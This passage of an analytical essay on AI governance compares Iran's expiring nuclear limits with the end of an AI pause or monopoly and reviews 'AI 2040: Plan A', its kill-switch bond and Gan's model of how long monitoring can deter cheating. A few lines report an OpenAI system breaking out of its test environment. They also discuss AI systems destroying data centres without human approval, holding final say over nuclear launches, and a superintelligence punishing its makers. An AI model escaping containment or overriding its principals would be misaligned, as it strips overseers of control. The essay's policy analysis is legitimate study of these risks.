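| UN limits on arms sales to and from Iran | October 2020 |
| UN limits on missile activity | October 2023 |
| Other countries' right to restore UN sanctions under the deal | October 2025 |
| Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges, all IR-1s | January 2026 |
| Caps on the stockpile and on enrichment, and a ban on enriching at the underground Fordow site | January 2031 |
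| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |

Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

If the IAEA had concluded early that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, the arms and missile limits would have ended then, along with some American and European sanctions otherwise due to end in October 2023. The limits on enrichment would have kept their original dates. Iran could therefore earn earlier relief through openness without one favourable report shortening the breakout time.

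The deal also let Iran prepare for the end of the centrifuge cap. Iran could test small numbers of advanced centrifuges from the start, as long as it did not accumulate the uranium they enriched. From January 2024, it could manufacture agreed numbers of its two most advanced types without their rotors, the spinning parts that enrich the uranium. From mid-2024, it could test up to 30 of those two types together. Iran would then have entered 2026 with tested designs and partly built centrifuges.

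A confidential plan that Iran had given the IAEA leaked in July 2016. Under the plan, Iran could replace its 5,060 old centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 new ones, up to five times as productive, from the eleventh year of the deal. Diplomats expected breakout time to fall to six months or less, and the formula gives three to five months.

Barack Obama had admitted the problem before the deal was complete. In April 2015 he told the American radio network NPR that a more relevant fear was that by year 13, 14 or 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". A State Department spokeswoman said afterwards that he had been describing what would happen without a deal, but the schedule fits the plainer reading that he meant the later years of the deal. Once the cap on the stockpile had also ended, Iran could have combined plenty of low-enriched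 uranium with better centrifuges, cutting the breakout time to weeks.

### The argument over the sunsets

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. He argued that Iran could get within reach of many bombs by complying with the deal. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat who opposed President Obama, also a Democrat, on the deal, thought Iran would be more dangerous after the limits ended because years of sanctions relief would have made it richer.

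The deal's defenders pointed out that without it, Iran was already within two or three months of having enough uranium for a bomb. Obama argued that a later president would have the same options as he did, including force, and would know more about Iran's programme. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary and a physicist who had negotiated the technical terms, described the deal as a long-term agreement in phases. Its stricter inspections and the ban on weapons were meant to continue after the numerical limits expired.

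Both sides mostly agreed about the breakout times but disagreed about what would happen before the limits expired. The sunsets made sense if relations or the government in Tehran might improve within 10 or 15 years, or if the parties could negotiate a replacement. The deal did little to bring about either. It set no date for talks on a successor, and Iran had no reason to accept new limits on enrichment when it could wait for the old ones to expire.

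Iran said that the NPT gave it the same right to enrich uranium as any other member, so it insisted that any exceptional limits have end dates. An AI monopoly would face the same demand from any government that believed it was entitled to develop frontier AI.

### How the deal broke down

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said Iran could be on the verge of a bomb soon after they took effect, even if it kept every rule. He also objected that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and before his election he had promised to abandon it. The sunsets were probably not decisive, but they gave him an argument against the deal that did not depend on Iran breaking it.

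Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps starting in July 2019. It could move fast partly because the deal had put about a thousand of its better centrifuges into storage without destroying them. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%. By 2024, American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

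Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the bombing started (EconoTimes, 2026, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*), enough for about nine bombs by the calculation above.

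The power to restore the old UN sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which forced Britain, France and Germany to decide whether to use it. Any member of the deal other than Iran could do so by declaring that Iran was seriously in breach, and no country could veto this. The three countries started the 30-day procedure on 28 August, but offered to postpone the deadline by six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The two sides could not agree, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the deadline.

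An expiring right to punish can thus encourage its holders to use it before it lapses, even if they would rather wait. An AI agreement whose penalties ended with the monopoly could produce a similar wave of accusations in its last months. The Iranian case also left a legal dispute over which rules apply. Iran, Russia and China rejected the European move and treated the UN resolution behind the deal as having expired on schedule in October, while Western governments hold that the sanctions are back in force.

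The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Trump signed an agreement that called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions on its oil, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* relayed a CBS News report from before the signing that described plans for Iran to go without enrichment for 15 to 20 years, though an Iranian source denied that Tehran had approved any text. American negotiators had evidently returned to the idea of a long but temporary limit. The ceasefire collapsed in July.

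In December 2026, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time, because the IAEA does not know how much highly enriched uranium is left or where it is. In the quarter before the agency's November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

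Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, a hidden workshop with only 200 advanced centrifuges could produce enough for a bomb in less than four weeks. It is unknown whether Iran has such a workshop or can get at its uranium. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reported that on 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3% ceiling on enrichment and said that no binding international agreement contained one.

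This history is an imperfect test of what happens when nuclear limits expire, because the deal broke down less than three years after it took effect and the caps on centrifuges and uranium had lost all practical force long before their end dates. Nobody can know whether Iran would have rushed to install new centrifuges in January 2026 or negotiated an extension. The history is better evidence about hedging. According to the CBS report in Iran Herald, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had sought to be at the threshold of a weapon, not to have one. If so, its latency did not deter an attack and helped to provoke one. Japan has far more bomb material at home, but its allies trust it and inspectors can see the material.

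### A dormant national AI programme

A government that hedged against the end of an AI monopoly would want to have most of the components of a frontier programme without running one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) names compute, talent and data as the core inputs. A programme also needs software and, ideally, the weights of an existing model to build on. Most of these have ordinary uses that an exclusive project would have no reason to forbid.

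| Asset | Lawful everyday use | How long it keeps its value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running commercial AI services | A few years, until newer chips make them uncompetitive |
| Power supply | Supplying other industries | Decades |
| Staff | Building models below the threshold | As long as they stay in practice |
| Training code and data | Building models below the threshold | Until methods move on |
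| Weights of permitted models | Commercial services and research | Until better models replace them |
| Weights of the project's frontier models | None outside the project's control | Probably months or a few years after the last update |

The first five rows describe a large commercial AI industry. A country with such an industry would have latency whether or not its government was hedging, as a country with enrichment plants does. Its engineers would also stay in practice, like the Nevada test teams. Abecassis and colleagues note that companies guard many of their best methods as trade secrets. A country would therefore need people who had used those methods.

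The breakout formula roughly applies to AI. The work still needed is the number of operations in a training run, and the rate is how fast a country's chips can perform them. An H100, an AI chip that analysts often use as a unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce a count by the research group Epoch AI of the chips in known AI clusters in October 2025. We can use this count to estimate how long each group of countries would need for a run of 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty.

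| | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 4 weeks |
| China | 231,000 | 4 months |
| G7 countries except the United States | 79,000 | 1 year |

No country could stop everything else and put all its chips into one run, and the count is incomplete and more than a year old. Still, the differences are large enough that a rule treating all members alike would leave some weeks from crossing the line and others a year or more away. Those with the longest breakout times would have the most reason to build data centres before the sunset.

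Better chips speed up training, as better centrifuges speed up enrichment. A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a stockpile of enriched uranium, because a country that starts with a strong permitted model can train it further instead of repeating the whole run. A cap on the size of new training runs would not account for this head start unless it also counted the training already done on the starting model.

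### Where the comparison fails

If Iran dilutes its uranium stockpile in front of inspectors, it would have to repeat the enrichment to get back to near bomb grade. But a government could delete an AI model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere. The four Western powers complained in November that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge about weights the first time anyone might have made an unrecorded copy, and no later inspection could restore it.

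The formula also fails if a state steals the project's frontier weights, because that state would have no training left to do and its breakout time would be close to zero. It would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to use it across an economy or a research programme. Limiting chips would therefore remain useful after a theft, but it would restrict how much the state could do with the model rather than how long it took to get it.

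The amount of work is also less certain for AI. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium to 90%, but better AI training methods can cut a country's breakout time even if the country adds no chips. And if the project's own models keep improving, a newcomer will need a more capable system to compete. An inspector could calculate how long a country would take to perform 10^27 operations, but not how long it would take to build a dangerous or a competitive system.

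AI latency may be easier to manage than nuclear latency in two respects. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, whereas a chip loses most of its competitive value within several years. A government that wanted to stay ready through a ten-year monopoly would have to replace its chips at least once, and the few countries that make advanced chips would see the orders. It would also need large amounts of electricity, and that use is hard to hide.

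But chips have far more lawful uses than centrifuges. A country with a single nuclear power station has little economic reason to build its own enrichment plant, so other governments ask why when it does. Almost any country has a good commercial reason to buy as many AI chips as it can afford, so an inspector who found a million of them would learn very little about the government's intentions.

### The demand for independent capability

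Some governments would probably want this kind of latency, judging by what researchers and former officials already recommend to them. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, published a blueprint with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. They wrote it for what they call bridge powers, countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to keep up with the frontier alone.

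The blueprint describes two dangers for bridge powers. If a bridge power relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, cut off its access or keep the best models to itself. If it avoids those models, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Open-weight models reduce the first danger, but the blueprint predicts that security agencies will block their release as they become more powerful. It concludes that bridge powers should build frontier models together.

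They want a partnership because of the cost. They project that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips would cost over $20 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. They propose pooling computing sites, including five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. By the same arithmetic, one such site would need more than nine months for a run of 10^27 operations, and all five together would need about two months. Pooling would therefore give countries with long breakout times a short one as a group.

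The blueprint is optimistic in places. It reports that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. But the count includes people who left decades ago and have well-paid jobs in California. The plan also depends on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in a footnote, so the United States could obstruct it as it obstructed Symphonie.

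The proposal is for an open partnership in a world without a monopoly, and it does not cover preparing for a sunset. But its case for acting now is nearly a definition of insurance hedging. Its supporters argue that the investment "preserves option value" because the data centres will still be useful at home if AI progress stalls, and members will have their own data centres if AI transforms the economy. A member of an exclusive project could use the same argument to justify the same data centres.

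An exclusive project might reduce this demand while it lasted. Bridge powers want access that nobody can cut off and a say in how the models behave, and a well-designed project could give them both. They would have much less reason to hedge if those rights continued after the sunset. If the rights ended with the monopoly, each member would again have to choose between dependence and weakness, on a date it had known for years. Its best protection would be to have the chips, power and engineers ready by then.

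## AI 2040: Plan A, a US-China pause with a planned restart

Chips, power stations and engineers accumulate while an AI agreement lasts, and they let its members race as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the most detailed recent plan for slowing AI, would allow this buildup but have both main rivals lose most of the new hardware if the agreement broke down. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, or AI that outdoes the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *Plan A* assumes good choices by the American government and tries to show every other government acting as it plausibly would.

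In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China the next year. Both countries stop training new models while they set up inspections. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. By 2035, the best systems match top human experts in practically every field and work faster and more cheaply. The governments then hold capability at that level for five years, while vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of reliably giving AI the goals its makers intend. Development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040.

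The economy would change quickly even during the pause. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), governments in the scenario have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the rest live well on a public dividend. Both countries would therefore have a lot to lose if the deal failed.

Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on competing rather than give way to an exclusive project. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast in August that he wants frontier companies in several countries, because if they were all in one, its government could nationalise them and leave one person in control of the world's most advanced AI. But the plan forbids development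 above a set level until a restart that everybody expects, so its members would face some of the same temptations as members of a temporary monopoly.

### Counted chips, open research and a hardware bond

The first safeguard is a count of the world's AI chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the scenario, explains that only a few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them. The two governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each would send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

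The owners would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other country could audit. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander estimates that it would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring equipment for each data centre built afterwards would cost 0.1% to 1% of the data centre's price.

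The plan also requires open research. Some data centres would only run finished models for customers, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Companies would do their research and training in other data centres, monitored by foreign inspectors. They would publish the research but keep the model weights secret. Outsiders could then spot a forbidden method early, and no company could build up a long lead in private. But a secret programme could also use the published research, so the plan aims for most progress to come from larger training runs, which a programme with few chips could not copy.

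The third safeguard works like a bond, a deposit that a party loses if it breaks a contract. By the mid-2030s, the new data centres would hold far more compute than existed before the deal, and that unused capacity would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. Every new data centre would therefore have kill switches that both governments could operate. In case somebody tampered with the switches, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. Each country could then easily seize its rival's machines if the deal broke down, and the owner would presumably wreck them first.

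The group calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". It would cover only hardware built under the deal, so both countries would keep the data centres they had at the start. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without the bond but would be riskier. Governments that feared a rival's superintelligence might otherwise fire missiles at the rival's data centres, and he hopes preparing a way to destroy the machines in advance would make a wider war less likely.

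### A secret project's chances

Suppose China kept the untraced 1.5% of its chips and used them to develop the most dangerous AI it could. According to Alexander, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate depends mainly on compute. One branch of the scenario gives a hidden Chinese programme the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million in early 2029, and companies use roughly half of them for AI research, so the hidden programme would have about 1/200 of their research compute. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its model of such programmes as a current best guess.

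A secret programme that started in 2030 and needed slightly more than ten years would succeed just after the planned restart. That margin is thin, given how much guesswork the estimate involves. A programme that began in 2037 could not realistically catch up using only hidden chips. Late in the deal, the greater danger would be a government that stopped obeying the rules in its large, licensed data centres, which the bond is meant to cover.

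### Why restart at all?

Alexander gives several reasons against an indefinite pause. Treaties fail, and he cites New START and the Iran deal as examples. A secret programme would have more time to work. Chips and training methods would also improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not keep track of every such computer.

AI 2040 compares Plan A with Plan S ("shut it all down"), in which governments stop making frontier AI more capable. It is sympathetic to Plan S, but argues that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. A hidden programme would also gain more under Plan S than under Plan A, because everybody else would have stopped advancing.

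AI 2040 says that readers should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to be fragile and more capable AI to be useful for safety research, and Plan S if they expect a stable deal and little help from the AI. The plans differ less than their names suggest, because the versions of Plan S that AI 2040 most favours also end in a restart, after several years of planning.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, prefers Plan S. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares argues that people who use AI to work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

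The record of arms treaties supports the group's doubts about Plan S, but it also counts against Plan A, whose deal would have to last about eleven years. Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty after slightly more than eleven years, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in its third year. In Plan A's favour, the 1963 test ban held partly because its members could keep developing weapons by testing them underground. Plan A would also let its members keep improving their AI for several years and profit from it throughout, so they would have less reason to leave than under a complete stop.

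### The last year before the restart

A bond could change the incentives in the last year of an agreement. In the game with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, suppose that each country's new data centres are worth 3 points to it and that both countries lose theirs if either breaks out.

| | B complies | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A breaks out** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A lone breakout is now worth 2 points instead of 5, so a country that expects its rival to comply should comply too, even in the last round. A country that expects its rival to break out should still break out, since −2 is better than −3. Mutual compliance and mutual breakout are both equilibria, so cooperation no longer has to fail just because both countries know when the game ends. The data centres would still be useful after the restart, so the bond would keep its value as 2040 approached.

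But the table assumes that the victim carries out the threat. If A breaks out, B gets 0 by leaving the data centres alone and −3 by destroying them. B would have good reason to destroy them only if that stopped the breakout or prevented something worse than losing the race.

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this weakness. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is broadly sympathetic to the plan, but points out that nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to strike, while Plan A needs the wronged side to strike and accept the same damage in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, that side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A new president might not share the fear of superintelligence that led a predecessor to sign the deal, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

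Davidson also doubts that inspectors would detect a breakout, and that governments would respond to it, quickly enough. The danger would be greatest close to 2040, when the most compute had accumulated. If a breakout gave a government a permanent lead, losing some hardware afterwards would matter little to it. The bond would then deter that government only if its rival could destroy the hardware before the breakout produced that lead.

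The threat would also be more serious for China than for the United States. According to Davidson, the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The United States has 80% of the older compute that the bond leaves untouched, and China has 8%. Destroying the new data centres would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth. This would give China a strong reason not to cheat, but also not to retaliate if the United States cheated.

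Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, though a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy. Davidson also suggests halting the construction of chips and data centres and allowing slow progress in software instead. That would leave less hardware to fight over, but better software is easier to leak to a secret programme.

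In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the last year passes without a breakout. Both governments are confident that no secret programme exists, because monitoring has improved and AI lie detectors have been reliable since 2037. Once they are also sure that their AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The systems begin to develop superintelligence only after this handover.

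The restart therefore differs from the sunset of a monopoly, because the countries would go forward together and AI systems would take over part of the enforcement. A government would have less reason to prepare a national programme for 2040 if it did not expect to be free to race then. The restart date could also move. Alexander says that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that the AI systems should have until 2100 if they need it. Rodriguez and Cox say that the pause can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved.

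That flexibility would complicate the final year, because the governments would have to agree that the systems were ready. If American officials were satisfied in 2039 and Chinese officials were not, the Americans could present a unilateral restart as the next step of the plan, and the Chinese could see it as a breakout.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that *AI 2040* says little about how governments would settle such a dispute. It cites the scenario's account of 2031, when a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The reviewer doubts that either country would place much of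 its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how they would resolve disagreements short of destruction.

The same reviewer thinks the warning would be less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a government would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who often disagree. A government might also use the kill switches to gain an advantage over its rival. If its country depended less on AI, it could do this by destroying both sides' data centres.

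One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that open research and the bond would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may be true of the middle years, when a bad decision could be reversed, but the argument is weaker for the restart, because a mistaken judgement about superintelligence might be irreversible.

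### Would governments agree to it?

In the scenario, China accepts the deal because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The critical review questions whether China will fall further behind, and whether its leaders would see a US lead of some months as a mortal threat. The team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. One country's interest in a deal may therefore be highest when the other's is lowest.

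Mowshowitz collects several more doubts. The entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily attack the centres there. Mowshowitz thinks the money might persuade the voters. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and a government that agreed with him would have no reason to pay for the plan. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked on the scenario, says Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for, since even a partial version would help.

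The writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, whereas in the scenario almost nothing important happens until the two countries make a deal. He sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, but he defends the plan as better than the alternatives.

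### Punishing a defector after the agreement ends

Plan A's bond punishes both sides if either breaks out. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 2026) proposes penalizing only the defector. Governments and companies would publicly declare that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. In the game above without the bond, a lone breakout earns 2 points more than compliance, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 points would remove the incentive to break out alone.

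The defector's own superintelligence would be the enforcer. Manheim reasons that a system with roughly human values would understand treachery and know about the declaration, probably from its training data. It could then punish its makers or refuse to reward them. A system that did not care about broken promises would also be dangerous to its makers, so they would be foolish to build it.

Manheim's penalty would take effect after the breakout succeeded, so it could deter cheating even on the last day. It would not need inspectors, kill switches or a treaty organisation, but governments would still have to agree on the rules that the declaration protected.

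A declaration would be weakest against a government that expects its AI to obey. Manheim accepts that an obedient AI is possible but argues that nobody could trust it. However, a government willing to break out alone has probably already convinced itself that it can control what it builds, and it would try to train the AI to take its side. Manheim claims only that a declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally", and making one would take very little effort.

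## How long an AI pause can be policed: a 2026 model

Plan A works only if each government can find a secret programme in the other country and respond in time. Gan's model estimates how much time a government would have to do this, and how that changes during a pause. In the main example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, but after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to keep both honest would cost more than the pause is worth to them. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress.

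The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The pause starts when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The model's account of AI progress comes from companion papers by Gan, including *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

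### How a follower catches up

The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, for example by adopting the leader's methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Gan calls this second process "diffusion". In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount, *a*, of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*.

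When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −*a* − *δG*

Starting from a gap of *G*<sub>0</sub>, the gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*<sub>0</sub> + *a*/*δ*)*e*<sup>−*δt*</sup> − *a*/*δ*

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*<sub>0</sub>/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

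The catch-up time is longer than the raw lead, which is the number of months the follower would need to cover the gap at its initial speed. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to copy. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, *u* is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Such a follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

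Gan's full model also allows research to speed up as AI improves. In this version, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

The inputs of 6 and 12 months are based on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Other evidence supports this estimate of the lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind in April.

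The one-year catch-up time is much less certain, because no leader has ever halted. Together with the raw lead, it also determines how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion from the leader. With a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight months.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. Neither country's best model improves during the pause, but a follower that started cheating after two years could do its own research four times as fast as at the beginning. The time it needs to catch up therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

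The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Because this window shrinks, a fixed target for inspectors becomes inadequate. Suppose the treaty gives inspectors a year to find any secret programme. If the follower starts one at month 12 and the inspectors find it ten months later, they have met their target, but the follower has already been ahead for more than a month.

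Arms control has long used a similar standard. The CIA's *DDCI Statement before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, on the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, includes the argument that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation "in time for us to respond appropriately". In Gan's model, inspectors have to get faster every month to keep meeting that standard.

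### The price of deterrence

Time to respond is useful only if both governments agree to pay for inspections. Gan models their decision as a game at a single review date, when each government either keeps pausing or advances in secret. A government that advances cannot reverse that choice, but one that keeps pausing can restart if inspectors catch the other cheating.

The payoffs follow the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with different numbers. A country that survives gets 1 point, plus up to 4 for strategic control. The two countries share control equally, unless one breaks out alone and takes all of it. A country loses 0.8 points for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

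| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out alone | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while its rival breaks out | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible, because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

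A government considering a breakout can gain 0.7 points if inspectors miss it (3.2 instead of 2.5) and lose 1.5 if they catch it (1.0 instead of 2.5). It breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If inspectors find a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month and the response window is *w* months, they catch it in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Deterrence therefore requires

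*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = 0.383

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.0319, so inspectors could take up to 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Inspections this slow can still deter a country because it has more to lose by getting caught than to gain by succeeding.

Monitoring at rate *m* takes 27*m* points from each country. Each gains 1.5 points when both pause instead of racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate, inspectors can deter a breakout only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

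The table shows what happens as the response window shrinks, assuming that restarting takes no time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would end up with 0.699 points after paying them, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that cooperation is possible, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

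Gan's version of deterrence also leaves a lot of risk. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters governments from breaking out, one that did so anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose 5.2 points, more than three times its gain from cooperation. The agreement would therefore give little protection against a government that misjudged its own interests.

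### What would extend the agreement

The last month in which cooperation is possible depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response.

| Change to the main example | Last month of possible cooperation |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
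| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

It is unclear how cheap reliable monitoring could be. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. Epoch AI concentrated on sites large enough to confirm from public sources, and inspectors with legal powers should do much better. But small data centres are far harder than large ones to distinguish from other buildings.

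The time needed to restart depends partly on how the agreement restrains its members. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that rely on verification with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. A country can abandon a verification agreement more suddenly, but its rival can abandon it just as fast. With built-in restrictions, a country that cheats may have spent a long time secretly learning to get around them, while its rival has to start from scratch. In Gan's model, a restart delay of only two months makes cooperation end eight months earlier.

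Matched safety research also helps, by making a joint pause less risky. In the main example, the follower's safety research adds knowledge only half as fast as the leader's. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe from a 36-month pause is 32% lower if the follower matches the leader while both comply. Applying that cut to the game lowers the risk when both pause from 10% to 6.8%, so cooperating is worth about 2.6 points instead of 2.5. Breaking out becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement lasts longer only if matching raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

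The leader could also make itself harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A's open research would probably have the opposite effect.

### Rivals of similar strength

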